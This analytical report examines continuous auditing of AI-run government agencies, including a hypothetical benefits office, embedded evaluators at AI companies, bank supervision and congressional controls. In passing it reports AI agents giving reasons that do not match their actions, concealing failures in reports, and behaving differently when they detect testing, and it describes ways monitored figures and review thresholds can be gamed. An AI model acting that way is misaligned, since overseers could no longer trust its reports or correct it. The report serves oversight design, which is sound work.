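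This problem appeared early in practice. In the Siemens pilot, Alles and colleagues treated preventing alarm floods as a critical task. They arranged the alarms in a hierarchy and sent each one to people according to their role. This spreads the work and helps people see which alarms matter most, but somebody still has to investigate them.

In Brazil in 2021, Alice examined 139,566 purchases, of which 35,461 were the CGU's responsibility. It issued 4,528 alerts about those, roughly 12 a day, but the CGU's audit system records a review of only 646 (14%). Rocha and colleagues point out that auditors and agencies may have settled other problems informally. Without records, though, nobody can tell how many of the remaining 3,882 alerts were false, how many led to a quiet correction, and how many pointed to real problems that everyone ignored.

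Careful review takes time even with good software. Between April 2022 and February 2023, the TCU used Alice to help examine 95 information technology tenders worth more than R$6 billion in total, according to TCU's *Tecnologia da Informação*. That is about two tenders a week. Sums that large justified the attention, but an audit office could not review thousands of small purchases as closely.

The usual solution is to ignore cases below a set value. In its new version, the TCU lets each organisation set its own limit, and gives R$10,000 and R$1 million as examples. With the lower limit, an organisation finds more possible irregularities but has higher running costs and more alerts to investigate. The higher limit suits offices with few investigators.

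A limit based on money would be a poor choice for the benefits office, where each wrongful refusal involves little money and the harm comes from repetition. Officials who know the limit can also stay below it. Vasarhelyi mentions a manager with authority to spend $1,000 who splits a larger purchase into several small ones. Auditors can look for split purchases, but that adds another test and more exceptions. They could also send a random sample of low-value exceptions for review, which would at least show what they miss because of the limit.

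An audit office that wants to run more tests therefore has to plan for the people who will review the results. The CGU expanded its use of Alice after its workforce shrank by 28% between 2012 and 2020. Automation let its auditors cover far more tenders than they could have read, but only a small share of alerts have a recorded review, which suggests that the staff shortage moved from reading tenders to following up on alerts.

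### What the tests check well and badly

Continuous auditing works best when the records contain the necessary information and the rule is clear. Software can compare every payment with an approved claim, find two payments for one invoice, or list former employees who can still log in. It can check all the records instead of a sample, which helps it find rare faults. A small sample could easily have missed the payslip rule, but a suitable test of every refusal would have found it quickly.

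Even a clear rule is not always easy to automate. When the CGU's auditors developed Alice, they started with a list of 21 common ways that tender notices restrict competition. They tried to write tests for 13 of these and dropped the tests that gave the worst results. This reduced false alarms, but the remaining tests covered the faults that were easiest to find, so an agency could pass every test while its more complicated faults went unexamined.

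Tests are worse at judging purpose. Software can confirm that a ministry bought 500 laptops at the market price, but the purchase is still a waste if nobody needs them. An auditor who asks the staff might find that out in an afternoon. Similarly, the benefits office could send a letter before every refusal, as the test requires, but allow applicants only one day to reply. The records would look correct unless somebody had thought to test the deadline.

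Fairness is also difficult to audit, because a test can show a gap without explaining it. If an office refuses self-employed people twice as often as employees, the cause might be real differences in income or a rule that demands documents self-employed people do not have. Finding the cause takes further investigation, and deciding whether the rule is fair requires a judgement about what the law is for.

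Automation can also remove people who notice problems that nobody has written a test for. Vasarhelyi describes a supervisor who signs off a clerk's invoices and can apply a "sniff test", which may catch something very unusual that the supervisor wasn't looking for. When a computer takes over the clerk's work, that check disappears. Vasarhelyi hoped pattern-recognition software might one day replace it. Modern AI could pick out odd refusal letters, but auditors would still have to decide whether an odd letter was wrong.

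The most serious limitation of continuous auditing is that it can miss errors in the agency's own rules. Michigan's MiDAS software followed the unemployment agency's rules, so checking each fraud finding against those rules would have passed many of the false accusations. Australia's Robodebt could have passed a daily check that it had divided annual income correctly, even though averaging alone could not lawfully prove a debt. To catch these errors, auditors would have had to compare the rules with the law or watch for signs from outside the agency, such as Michigan judges rejecting most of the fraud findings that people appealed. Software could have counted those rulings, but judges first had to decide that the findings were wrong.

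## Could continuous auditing follow an agency run by AI?

Software can check an office's payments and letters every night, but in an AI-run office the rules behind them can change just as often, so auditors would have to monitor both. Nobody is known to have audited a government agency this way. However, researchers and officials have proposed most of the parts of such an audit, and in autumn 2026 two AI companies began letting outside evaluators work inside them.

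### What people have proposed

Many public bodies approve a system once and then leave it alone. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six officials from six German agencies, who said that data protection and security officers can veto a project. Project teams consult these officers when introducing something new, such as a kind of data, a stage of testing or a feature. After approval, few people treat oversight as a continuing job. An edit to the benefits office's instructions would probably not count as something new, so nobody would review it. The six officials all came from one training course and can't represent every government, but their accounts were consistent.

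Schmitz and colleagues want to move much of the oversight into the departments that use the AI, because AI agents produce too many events for a separate unit to discuss each one. The people who run a system would then also watch it, which is closer to continuous monitoring than to auditing.

Bill English, who is in charge of technology and AI at the US General Services Administration's inspector general's office, made a similar call in a July speech, reported by Bordoloi (2026) in *Federal Agencies Need Continuous AI Oversight, GSA AI Chief Says*. He said that annual assessments no longer suffice for AI systems that can change significantly within weeks or months. But he was talking about security and risk reviews and about what agencies should do themselves, and he did not commit any inspector general to a new kind of audit.

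GAO has not committed to a standing feed of data from agencies either, and its *AI Strategy* (2026), published in August, does not propose one. The strategy's chapter "Establish Continuous Monitoring" covers what GAO's own AI tools cost, how well they work, and when to drop them. For audits of other agencies' use of AI, the strategy offers training for GAO's staff and a staff group that collaborates on such audits.

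Two proposals for AI companies are more detailed. Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors, who report to a company's board, check different things at different intervals. The auditors would review committees and decision rights once a year, because these change slowly. After a serious incident, they could return to the riskiest areas every three or six months, or do a limited review in six to eight weeks. Software would test access controls and logs continuously. Gomez and colleagues cite Minkkinen and others, who argued in a 2022 paper that continuous methods can "keep pace with the AI system's evolution", but they don't recommend checking everything continuously, because that takes money, engineering work and skills that many audit teams lack.

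*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that outside auditors issue a certificate that can lapse and that lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would be flagged or downgraded until an auditor reviewed the system again. Aviation and information security already have similar rules. For AI, there is no agreement yet on how large a change must be to count as material. If every edit counted, a benefits office that edited its AI's instructions weekly would hardly ever have a valid certificate.

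Caputo's proposal relies on the courts. Agencies would keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in an official action, covering its purpose, tests, monitoring and versions. Judges would defer to agencies that had audited their systems to a set standard. Unlike the other proposals, this would give an agency's own lawyers a reason to want good records.

### Four records from the benefits office

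None of these proposals was written for a benefits office, but an auditor could adapt them to one run by AI. The auditor would need four things from the office.

Continuous auditors could use a dated log of every change to the models, instructions and permissions. Each entry would show the old and new text, who made the change, and the first case it applied to. The agency's computer could also stamp each decision with a short code, called a hash, calculated from the exact instructions in force. Changing a single word of the instructions produces a different code. If a decision carried a code that was not in the log, someone would have changed the instructions without recording it.

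The auditor also needs a record of who approved each change and under what authority. The person who edits the instructions should not be able to write to this record.

People would also re-examine a random sample of decisions. If reviewers took 20 refusals and 20 approvals a week and spent half an hour on each, the work would take 20 hours, or half of one person's working week. The same sample for each of the government's 445 high-impact AI uses would take about 220 full-time reviewers. This would be a large commitment for watchdogs that are losing staff, though many of those uses involve far fewer decisions than a benefits office makes.

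Finally, the auditor needs to know how many people the office approves, refuses or keeps waiting, broken down by kind of work, age, region and so on. A fault that barely changes the overall refusal rate may be obvious in the figures for one group.

### One unauthorised change, day by day

Suppose an employee adds the payslip rule to the software's instructions one Monday without approval. As before, the rule adds ten wrongful refusals a week to the usual 200, out of 1,000 applications. The table shows roughly when each test could reveal the change.

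| Test | What it would find | Day | Households wrongly refused by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the change log with the approvals | An edit that nobody approved | 1 | 1 or 2 |
| Check for letters before refusals | Refusals without a letter | 3 | 4 |
| Re-examine 20 refusals a week | Three refusals with the same fault | 22 | 31 |
| Statistics by group | More refusals of casual workers | 34 | 49 |
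| Overall refusal rate | 21% instead of 20% | 134 | 190 |
| Ordinary audit | A pattern in the refused files | 700 | 1,000 |

The sample would contain about one payslip case a week. A single case looks like a mistake, so the table assumes that reviewers wait for three. For the group statistics, it assumes that casual workers submit 100 applications a week and receive eight of the ten wrongful refusals, which raises their refusal rate from 20% to 28%. The auditors follow 20 groups and accept one false alarm a year across all of them. If the extra refusals were spread evenly, no group would stand out, and the auditors would have to wait for the overall refusal rate to show the problem.

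The fastest test is also the easiest to get around. A supervisor could approve the edit as a routine step to speed up incomplete files, and the log would then match the approvals. Someone who knows the statute would have to read the edit itself to catch that on the first day. At four edits a week and half an hour each, this would take a manageable two hours a week, but it would be impractical if the office let software rewrite its own instructions hundreds of times a day.

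A supplier's update is harder to see because there may be no edit to read. The code on each decision covers the office's instructions, but not a model that runs on the supplier's computers. Providers sometimes change a model's behaviour without changing its name, as happened in the test with the invented investment fund. If the new version refused incomplete files without sending a letter, the letter check would still catch it in about three days. Auditors could also run a set of old applications through the system every night and compare the results with the correct decisions. If enough of those applications lacked a payslip, the auditors could spot the change on day 1.

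Rare faults take much longer to find. If the rule wrongly refused two households a week instead of ten, the reviewers would need about 15 weeks to see three cases. They could read five times as many files, but that would take two and a half people's time instead of half of one person's.

Each of these dates is for the alarm, not the correction.

### Can auditors trust the records?

The office's software would produce much of this evidence about itself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which AI agents gave reasons that did not reflect what drove their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. So auditors shouldn't rely on the software's explanation of why it refused someone.

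Auditors can get better evidence if a separate program records what goes into the AI system and what comes out. The program would send copies directly to the inspector general, in storage that the agency can add to but not alter. Auditors can then compare the log's totals with records the agency does not control. If the log shows 200 refusals in a week but the mailing contractor posted 210 refusal letters, ten refusals are missing from the log.

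Continuous auditing works only where a computer records the event. A manager's phone call to the person who edits the AI's instructions, for example, would not appear in any log. Schmitz and colleagues point out that many public bodies still use partly manual processes spread across old systems, and they advise designers not to assume that overseers can see everything.

Officials may also learn which figures the auditors watch and improve those without improving the decisions. Suppose the software left applications without a payslip pending forever instead of refusing them. The refusal rate would fall and no letter would be missing, but the households would still get no money. An auditor who sampled only decided cases would miss these applications, so the sample has to come from all the applications the office receives.

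A test of an AI model can fail in ways that a test of people can't. A supplier might train its next model on the auditors' test applications. The model would then do well on those applications but no better on real ones. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on test material without the auditors' consent. Auditors can also hide recognisable data in the tests to check later whether a model was trained on it. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is a reason to prefer real cases. If reviewers draw their sample after the office has decided the cases, neither the staff nor the software can single out the sampled cases for special care.

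### Who checks the auditors' tools?

Gomez and colleagues cite another objection from Minkkinen and others that automated audit tools also need oversight, as do any tools used to oversee them, which could lead to an "infinite regress".

In practice, people can stop the regress by testing a tool on cases where they already know the answer. An inspector general could put 50 wrongful refusals into the auditors' copy of the data each quarter. If the tool flagged 40 of them, it would be missing roughly one in five faults of that kind. It might still miss kinds of faults that nobody had thought to include. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes adding a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal.

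The people in this arrangement can also make mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue," in which users who must approve one AI action after another stop checking them closely. People also tend to accept a system's suggestion when it is wrong, and they agree with it more often if they see it before deciding for themselves. Over time, people who rely on automation lose the skills they would need to correct it.

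The paper describing these effects is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from programmers and essay writers, so the size of the effects in a benefits office is unknown. The precautions are still easy to take. Reviewers can decide each sampled case before they see what the software decided. Their supervisor can slip in a few cases with known errors to check whether they are still paying attention. Reviewers can also spend part of the week deciding new applications from scratch to keep up their knowledge of the rules.

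An inspector general with 1,000 decisions a week to re-examine might use an AI system to do it. The system could read every file, but it might have the same faults as the one it was checking. If both treated a missing payslip as proof of a high income, the audit would miss all ten wrongful refusals. People reading 20 refusals a week would come across about one of the ten.

Using a different supplier's model may not be enough, because different models can share a bias, as they did in the investment fund experiment. AI is safer for work that people can easily verify, such as finding every refusal that mentions a payslip. GAO similarly requires people to review AI-generated content before it informs an audit, and it does not let AI replace first-hand evidence from site visits.

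### Access and independence

The benefits office's files contain incomes, addresses and family details. An inspector general already has a legal right to the agency's records, so privacy mainly limits what the auditors can publish. Even a statistic can identify someone in a small group, so the auditors could withhold figures for any group with fewer than, say, 20 applications a month.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle at the supplier, which may refuse to show outsiders how it built the model. Gomez and colleagues describe compromises such as a secure room where auditors can read but not copy, or access limited in time and volume. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, studied the private reasoning of two OpenAI models under such limits. The department would have the most leverage to demand such access before it signed the contract. Auditors who don't get it can offer only limited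 assurance and should explain what they could not check.

Auditors who follow an office all year may become too friendly with it. They may start to see its problems as the staff do, or hope for a job there. *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows several remedies from financial auditing, including public disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between an auditor and a company it audits. Audit firms should also avoid depending on one client for much of their income. Other industries often cap one client's share at 10% or 15%, but there are so few leading AI companies that a specialist firm might struggle to stay below that.

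The benefits office could send its log to the inspector general's building every night. The transfers would continue indefinitely, but reviewers could leave the case after a year or two, and none would need a desk in the office.

### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies are now trying out having outside evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, Anthropic committed to hosting independent evaluators with the kind of access its employees have. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to do the same on 12 September.

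Evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development, so these tests could not have caught it. The German agencies' approvals are also badly timed, but they come too early and miss what happens afterwards.

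Anthropic began with Accenture, a consulting firm. According to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for this work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

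The next appointment went further. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit, had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR staff got company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*.

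METR can publish without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic may require it to remove information in a few preset categories, such as customer data, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR has the highest of three levels of access. At the lowest level, the biosecurity group SecureBio does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic compares the scheme to the examiners whom banking regulators station inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its regulator, Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement.

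OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors, named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the systems that monitor models |
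| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will stay for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

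Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms do not meet Altman's pledge.

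OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. OpenAI can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly.

Employees may be reluctant to talk in any case. In October, before the pilots were announced, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the dispute could discourage the informal conversations that Von Arx thinks evaluators need to find their blind spots. An inspector general has an advantage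 because the law protects the identity of employees who complain.

These arrangements would not replace an audit of the benefits office. An evaluator at the supplier might discover that a new model deceives its users, but would not see a payslip rule that the office wrote into the model's instructions. The inspector general would see the rule but not how the supplier trained the model. To link the two reviews, the department could require the supplier to pass on relevant findings and to announce every new version before the office used it.

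### What anyone has tried

Most of the proposals for auditing AI continuously are still on paper. The table shows where each stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Who would check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight by the departments that use AI (Schmitz and colleagues) | The agency itself | Some officials have worked in mixed teams and report better results, but nobody has tested the full proposal on AI agents |
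| Continuous risk reviews in federal agencies (English) | The agency itself | A call in a speech, though agencies already scan their networks often |
| Internal audit at several speeds (Gomez and colleagues) | Auditors who report to the board | On paper for AI companies; ordinary companies use the separate methods |
| Certificates that lapse (*Frontier AI Auditing*) | Outside auditors | On paper for AI; in use in other industries |
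| Dossiers and deference to audited systems (Caputo) | Courts | On paper |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside nonprofits and firms | Under way at Anthropic and OpenAI since autumn 2026 |
| The four records from the benefits office | An inspector general | On paper as a whole; organisations have used automated tests and human samples separately |

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades audits at four levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. It describes the lowest level as the best of current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the audited company, but the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

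METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed several AI companies and is the closest thing to a completed trial. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR designed the assessment to be repeated at intervals, whether or not a company releases a new model. But the companies approved which private information METR could disclose. An assessment every few months would also miss a change that lasted three weeks.

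An inspector general could test the benefits office design on one existing system that helps decide claims, without waiting for an AI-run agency. For six months, the agency would send the inspector general its change log and approvals, and reviewers would re-examine 40 decisions a week. Meanwhile, a small team would make unauthorised changes to a copy of the system that handles only invented applications, mix the results into the auditors' data, and keep the dates of the changes secret. How long the auditors took to find each change would be better evidence than the estimates above, and the changes they missed would be the most useful result.

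## What has to follow a warning for an agency to be redirected?

A warning helps only if someone with power over the agency acts on it in time, and even continuous oversight does not guarantee that. Federal supervisors monitored Silicon Valley Bank year-round and told it about serious weaknesses 16 months before it failed in March 2023, but the bank had still not fixed them when it closed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

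Silicon Valley Bank mainly served technology and life science companies. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new deposits into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion. Managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank.

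The bank's main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which had about 20 people assigned to the bank. They regularly met its managers and read its reports, and they examined some subjects in depth. The dates below come from the Federal Reserve's own review of April 2023, mainly the *Executive Summary*.

| Date | What the Federal Reserve did | Days before the failure |
|---|---|---|
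| 5 June 2019 | Raised the oldest finding still open at the end, about checks on the bank's technology | 1,374 |
| 2 November 2021 | Issued six findings on how the bank prepared for withdrawals | 493 |
| 31 May 2022 | Issued three findings on its board, internal audit and risk management | 283 |
| 17 August 2022 | Lowered some of its ratings, the first downgrade since at least 2017 | 205 |
| 15 November 2022 | Told the bank that its model of interest rate risk was unreliable | 115 |
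| 14 February 2023 | Named the bank as an example of significant risk in a briefing for the central bank's board | 24 |

When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as similar banks. According to a dated list from the Federal Reserve, 15 of them had been open for more than a year. Supervisors had also spent over seven months drafting an informal enforcement agreement, but the bank failed before they delivered it.

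More frequent checks would have made little difference to the findings on withdrawals, because the supervisors already had them and almost all of the delay was correction delay. According to the review, the cause was a habit of gathering more evidence and seeking agreement. In November 2021, for example, staff thought the six findings showed basic faults, but the bank had received a satisfactory rating in July and they doubted they could reasonably change it so soon. Staff also described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof.

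The bank's managers sometimes changed how they measured risk instead of reducing it. In April 2022, after the bank had exceeded its own limit on interest rate risk, they adopted new assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits. An AI-run office could similarly respond to a warning by changing the test that produced it.

The supervisors did not know everything, though. They rated the bank's liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals, as satisfactory until the bank failed, and they issued no formal finding on interest rates until November 2022. Many of the 31 findings were about computer systems, and fixing those systems would not have stopped the withdrawals.

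In the review, the Federal Reserve was also judging itself. Its inspector general published a separate report, *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), more than six months after the bank failed. The Federal Reserve has since started a new review and, in *Independent Review of the 2023 U.S. Bank Failures*, describes its first as rushed and limited in scope. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a July letter with questions about whether the new review is a waste of money.

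Depositors can leave a bank in a day, so a bank can pass the point of no return overnight. Applicants can't switch to another benefits office, which gives overseers more time but also means that no sudden crisis forces them to act. An agency could refuse ten households a week under the payslip rule for years without anything collapsing. Bank supervisors can also take enforcement action, whereas GAO and inspectors general can only recommend changes.

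Congress could try to remove the hesitation by deciding in advance what must follow a warning. Since 1991, US law has required bank regulators to take specific steps when a bank's capital falls below set levels. This requirement did not help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose capital still had the highest rating. An automatic response works only if it depends on the right measure, so the law would also need to let people act on other evidence.

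### Who can redirect a federal agency?

| Who | What they can do | Time at best | What can hold it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the agency | Order the staff to change course | A day | The head may disagree with the finding, or may have ordered the change |
| OMB | Issue instructions to agencies, or put conditions on the release of money | Weeks | Agencies may be slow to comply |
| A federal court | Order the agency to stop, by an injunction | Days | Someone whom the change harms has to sue, and the agency can appeal |
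| Congress, by a hearing | Question officials in public | Weeks | Officials do not have to change anything afterwards |
| Congress, by a spending ban or other condition | Forbid a specific action | About three months in the case below | Both chambers have to agree, and the president has to sign or Congress has to override a veto |
| Congress, by a new permanent law | Change the agency's duties | Usually years | The same, without a deadline that forces a vote |

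The head of an agency can redirect it faster than anyone else, and AI could make the change faster still. In the invented case, the department head ordered a return to the old practice in March, and caseworkers were following it again in June. In an AI-run office, an employee could restore the old instructions the same afternoon, but the department head would still need time to read the report and decide.

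How quickly OMB's changes take effect depends on the agencies, as its rules for federal grants show. OMB first issued these rules, the Uniform Guidance, in December 2013, and agencies adopted them within the year it allowed. OMB made further changes in August 2020, and by that November the National Science Foundation had added a new power to end grants to its standard conditions. The Department of Health and Human Services did not update its regulations until October 2024, more than four years after OMB's change, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Uniform Grants Regulation* (2026).

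A judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours if the harm is urgent. The order usually lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can then consider a longer injunction. But a refused household would first have to find out about the payslip rule and get a lawyer. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court ruled that judges probably cannot use an injunction to protect people outside the case, so the household's lawyer might have to bring a class action to get the rule suspended for everyone.

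### How Congress blocked a rule on grants

In September 2026, Congress blocked a White House proposal to replace the Uniform Guidance with a binding regulation by writing a ban into the continuing resolution. OMB and 41 agencies had issued the proposal on 29 May. Among other things, the regulation would direct senior appointees to use their own judgement on grant applications and not defer to expert reviewers. Any later OMB amendments would also bind agencies and grant recipients without each agency having to update its own rules.

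| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 29 May | OMB and the agencies publish the proposal | 0 |
| 2 August | The Senate Appropriations Committee publishes the text of a ban | 65 |
| 8 August | The Senate passes the continuing resolution | 71 |
| 1 September | The House passes it | 95 |
| 2 September | The president signs it | 96 |
| 1 October | OMB's target date for the new regulation | 125 |
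| 11 December | The ban ends | 196 |

Under the ban, the rule "or a substantially similar rule, shall not be issued or finalized" through 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). If OMB had rushed the rule out before the president signed, the ban would have suspended it.

Two things helped Congress act within 96 days. It had to pass a funding law to avoid a shutdown, so supporters of the ban did not need a separate bill. OMB had also announced its plan four months before it wanted the regulation in place. No such announcement would precede a change to an AI system's instructions, so discovering the change would add to the 96 days. If Congress took 96 days to ban the payslip rule after learning of it, another 137 households would lose their benefit in that time.

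OMB also kept preparing the rule despite the ban, and on 4 November it announced consultations with tribal governments for the following week (Legal 500's *Tribes* (2026)). The Senate's drafts of the full-year spending bills leave the ban out, although the chair and the senior Democrat of its appropriations committee say keeping it is a top priority, according to Steptoe. If Congress doesn't extend the ban, OMB can finalise the rule after 11 December, about ten weeks later than it had planned.

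Other agencies have taken up parts of the proposal. More than 100 organisations told Congress on 5 November that the Education Department and NSF had proposed rules that mirror it, and that NASA and three other departments had tried to put parts of it into their grant policies (Inside Higher Ed, *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*, 2026). The organisations say this contradicts the ban.

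The agencies may not have meant to evade the ban. NSF published its proposal on 24 June and the Education Department on 24 August, both before the ban became law, according to *Congress Froze the OMB Grant Rule Until December 11* (2026), an article by Granted, a company that sells grant-writing software. It is also unclear whether "a substantially similar rule" covers a rule that one agency makes for its own grants. Even so, much of the policy could take effect in pieces while the single rule that contained it was on hold.

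### Making a change wait

Overseers could also slow the agency to a speed they can follow. One way is a notice-and-wait rule, which requires an agency to announce a change and wait a set period before making it. The Privacy Act has such a rule for computer matching, in which agencies compare records to check, for example, who qualifies for a benefit. An agency must send the matching agreement to two congressional committees and wait 30 days before it takes effect. The committees cannot veto the agreement, because the Supreme Court ended such vetoes in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), but they have time to object publicly or draft a ban.

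This rule is in force, but it would not cover the payslip rule, which doesn't involve matching records. The Administrative Procedure Act, the main US law on rulemaking, might not require a notice either. It usually requires agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments, but it exempts grants, as the Congressional Research Service points out, and the same clause exempts benefits. An agency can waive the exemption, and Congress could remove it.

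If Congress required 30 days' notice of every change to the office's instructions, outsiders could read the payslip rule before it harmed anyone. But an office that edits its instructions four times a week would publish about 200 notices a year, and few people would read them all. The office could also split the payslip rule across several notices. One could redefine a "complete" application, and another, a month later, could let the software refuse incomplete ones.

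Some laws require agencies to give notice but not to wait before acting. Under the committee's text for the continuing resolution, OMB and the Energy Department must tell the appropriations committees within three days after each use of certain spending powers. This takes the agencies almost no time, but the committees can respond only after the powers have been used.

### Releasing money in stages

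Congress can also hold back part of an agency's money until the agency meets a condition. For years, it barred the Internal Revenue Service from using its computer modernisation funds until the agency had submitted a spending plan that GAO had reviewed. OMB can attach its own conditions when it releases money, within the limits of the Impoundment Control Act.

When an office is about to automate, Congress might release a quarter of the software budget for a trial on 250 applications a week, and the rest after the inspector general has checked the results. This would be a good way to catch problems before they affected everyone, and it might also keep enough caseworkers in place to undo the change. If there were three checks and each took two months, the full system would arrive six months late.

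The method cannot control changes that cost nothing, such as the payslip rule or moving the caseworkers to the telephones. An agency could also avoid a review by splitting a purchase into contracts too small to need one, or by adding the new system to an existing contract.

### Letting authority expire

Congress often gives an agency a power for a limited time. If it let the benefits office automate refusals for only two years, the office would then have to return and justify the practice, and opponents could stop it by blocking the renewal. Without a time limit, they would normally have to get a new law through both chambers.

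Congress often renews expiring powers in bulk. The September continuing resolution extended programmes for farming, flood insurance, cybersecurity, transport, veterans, housing and more, according to The Trucker (2026). For grain inspection, it simply changed the date in the law from 30 September 2025 to 11 December 2026, as the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* shows. A renewal like that does not require anyone to examine how the programme works.

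Expiry causes no delay until the deadline, but a missed deadline can stop a service that people depend on. Expiry also does not control what an agency does before then. At four edits a week, the benefits office could change its instructions more than 400 times during a two-year authorisation. It could also move tasks one at a time to systems that operate under permanent powers, leaving little to expire.

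### Reviewing a change because of what it does

The European Union's AI Act ties review to the effect of a change. The provider of a "high-risk" AI system has to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it into use, and again after a "substantial modification". A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include software that public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits.

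The rule doesn't yet apply to these systems. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026).

If a European benefits office adopted the payslip rule, it might not have to repeat the assessment. The software's purpose would stay the same, so this would depend on whether the edit affected compliance, for example with the accuracy requirement. For most uses outside biometrics, including benefits, the provider carries out the assessment itself. An office that made a substantial modification would become the provider and could end up assessing its own rule. That would be faster than an outside review but would give outsiders less protection.

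The Act also assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after it goes into use, which Gardhouse and colleagues consider unrealistic for AI agents. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent's behaviour can shift as it interacts with people and other systems. For instance, software that keeps notes on past cases might gradually become stricter about incomplete files without anyone editing it, so a review that waits for an edit might never start. Reed and colleagues conclude that supervision after the fact no longer works for managing such risks.

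### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI medical devices get some changes approved in advance. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which lists the planned changes, explains how the maker will test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those changes without asking again. A significant change outside the plan generally needs a new submission. Congress put this system into law in December 2022, and the FDA published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

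The scheme covers medical devices, so a benefits office would need its own version. The office's plan could allow a new model version if it decided at least 495 of 500 old applications correctly and did not raise the refusal rate for any group by more than half a percentage point. The office could then install an update within a day of passing the tests. A new ground for refusal, such as a missing payslip, would be outside the plan and have to wait for approval.

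Most of the delay comes at the start, when reviewers examine the plan. The FDA aims to decide on most ordinary device submissions within 90 days, not counting the time companies take to answer questions. An office might wait about as long for approval of its first plan but avoid that wait on later updates.

Much depends on the plan's wording. A phrase like "improvements to the handling of incomplete applications" could cover almost anything, including the payslip rule. Even a precise plan could allow a large change if the office made it gradually and every step passed the tests.

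### Changes split into small steps

Requiring review only for large changes gives an agency a reason to make small ones. Suppose the benefits office needs a review before any edit that raises its refusal rate by more than half a percentage point. The payslip rule would raise the rate from 20% to 21%, so it would need a review. But if the office introduced the rule in four regions of equal size, one at a time, each edit would raise the overall rate by only a quarter of a point, and none would need a review.

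The remedy is to compare each edit with the last reviewed version, not with last week's version. The first two regions would bring the increase to exactly half a point, and the third would bring it to three quarters of a point, which would require a review. By then half the applicants would already face the payslip rule, so the reviewer should also be able to reverse the earlier edits.

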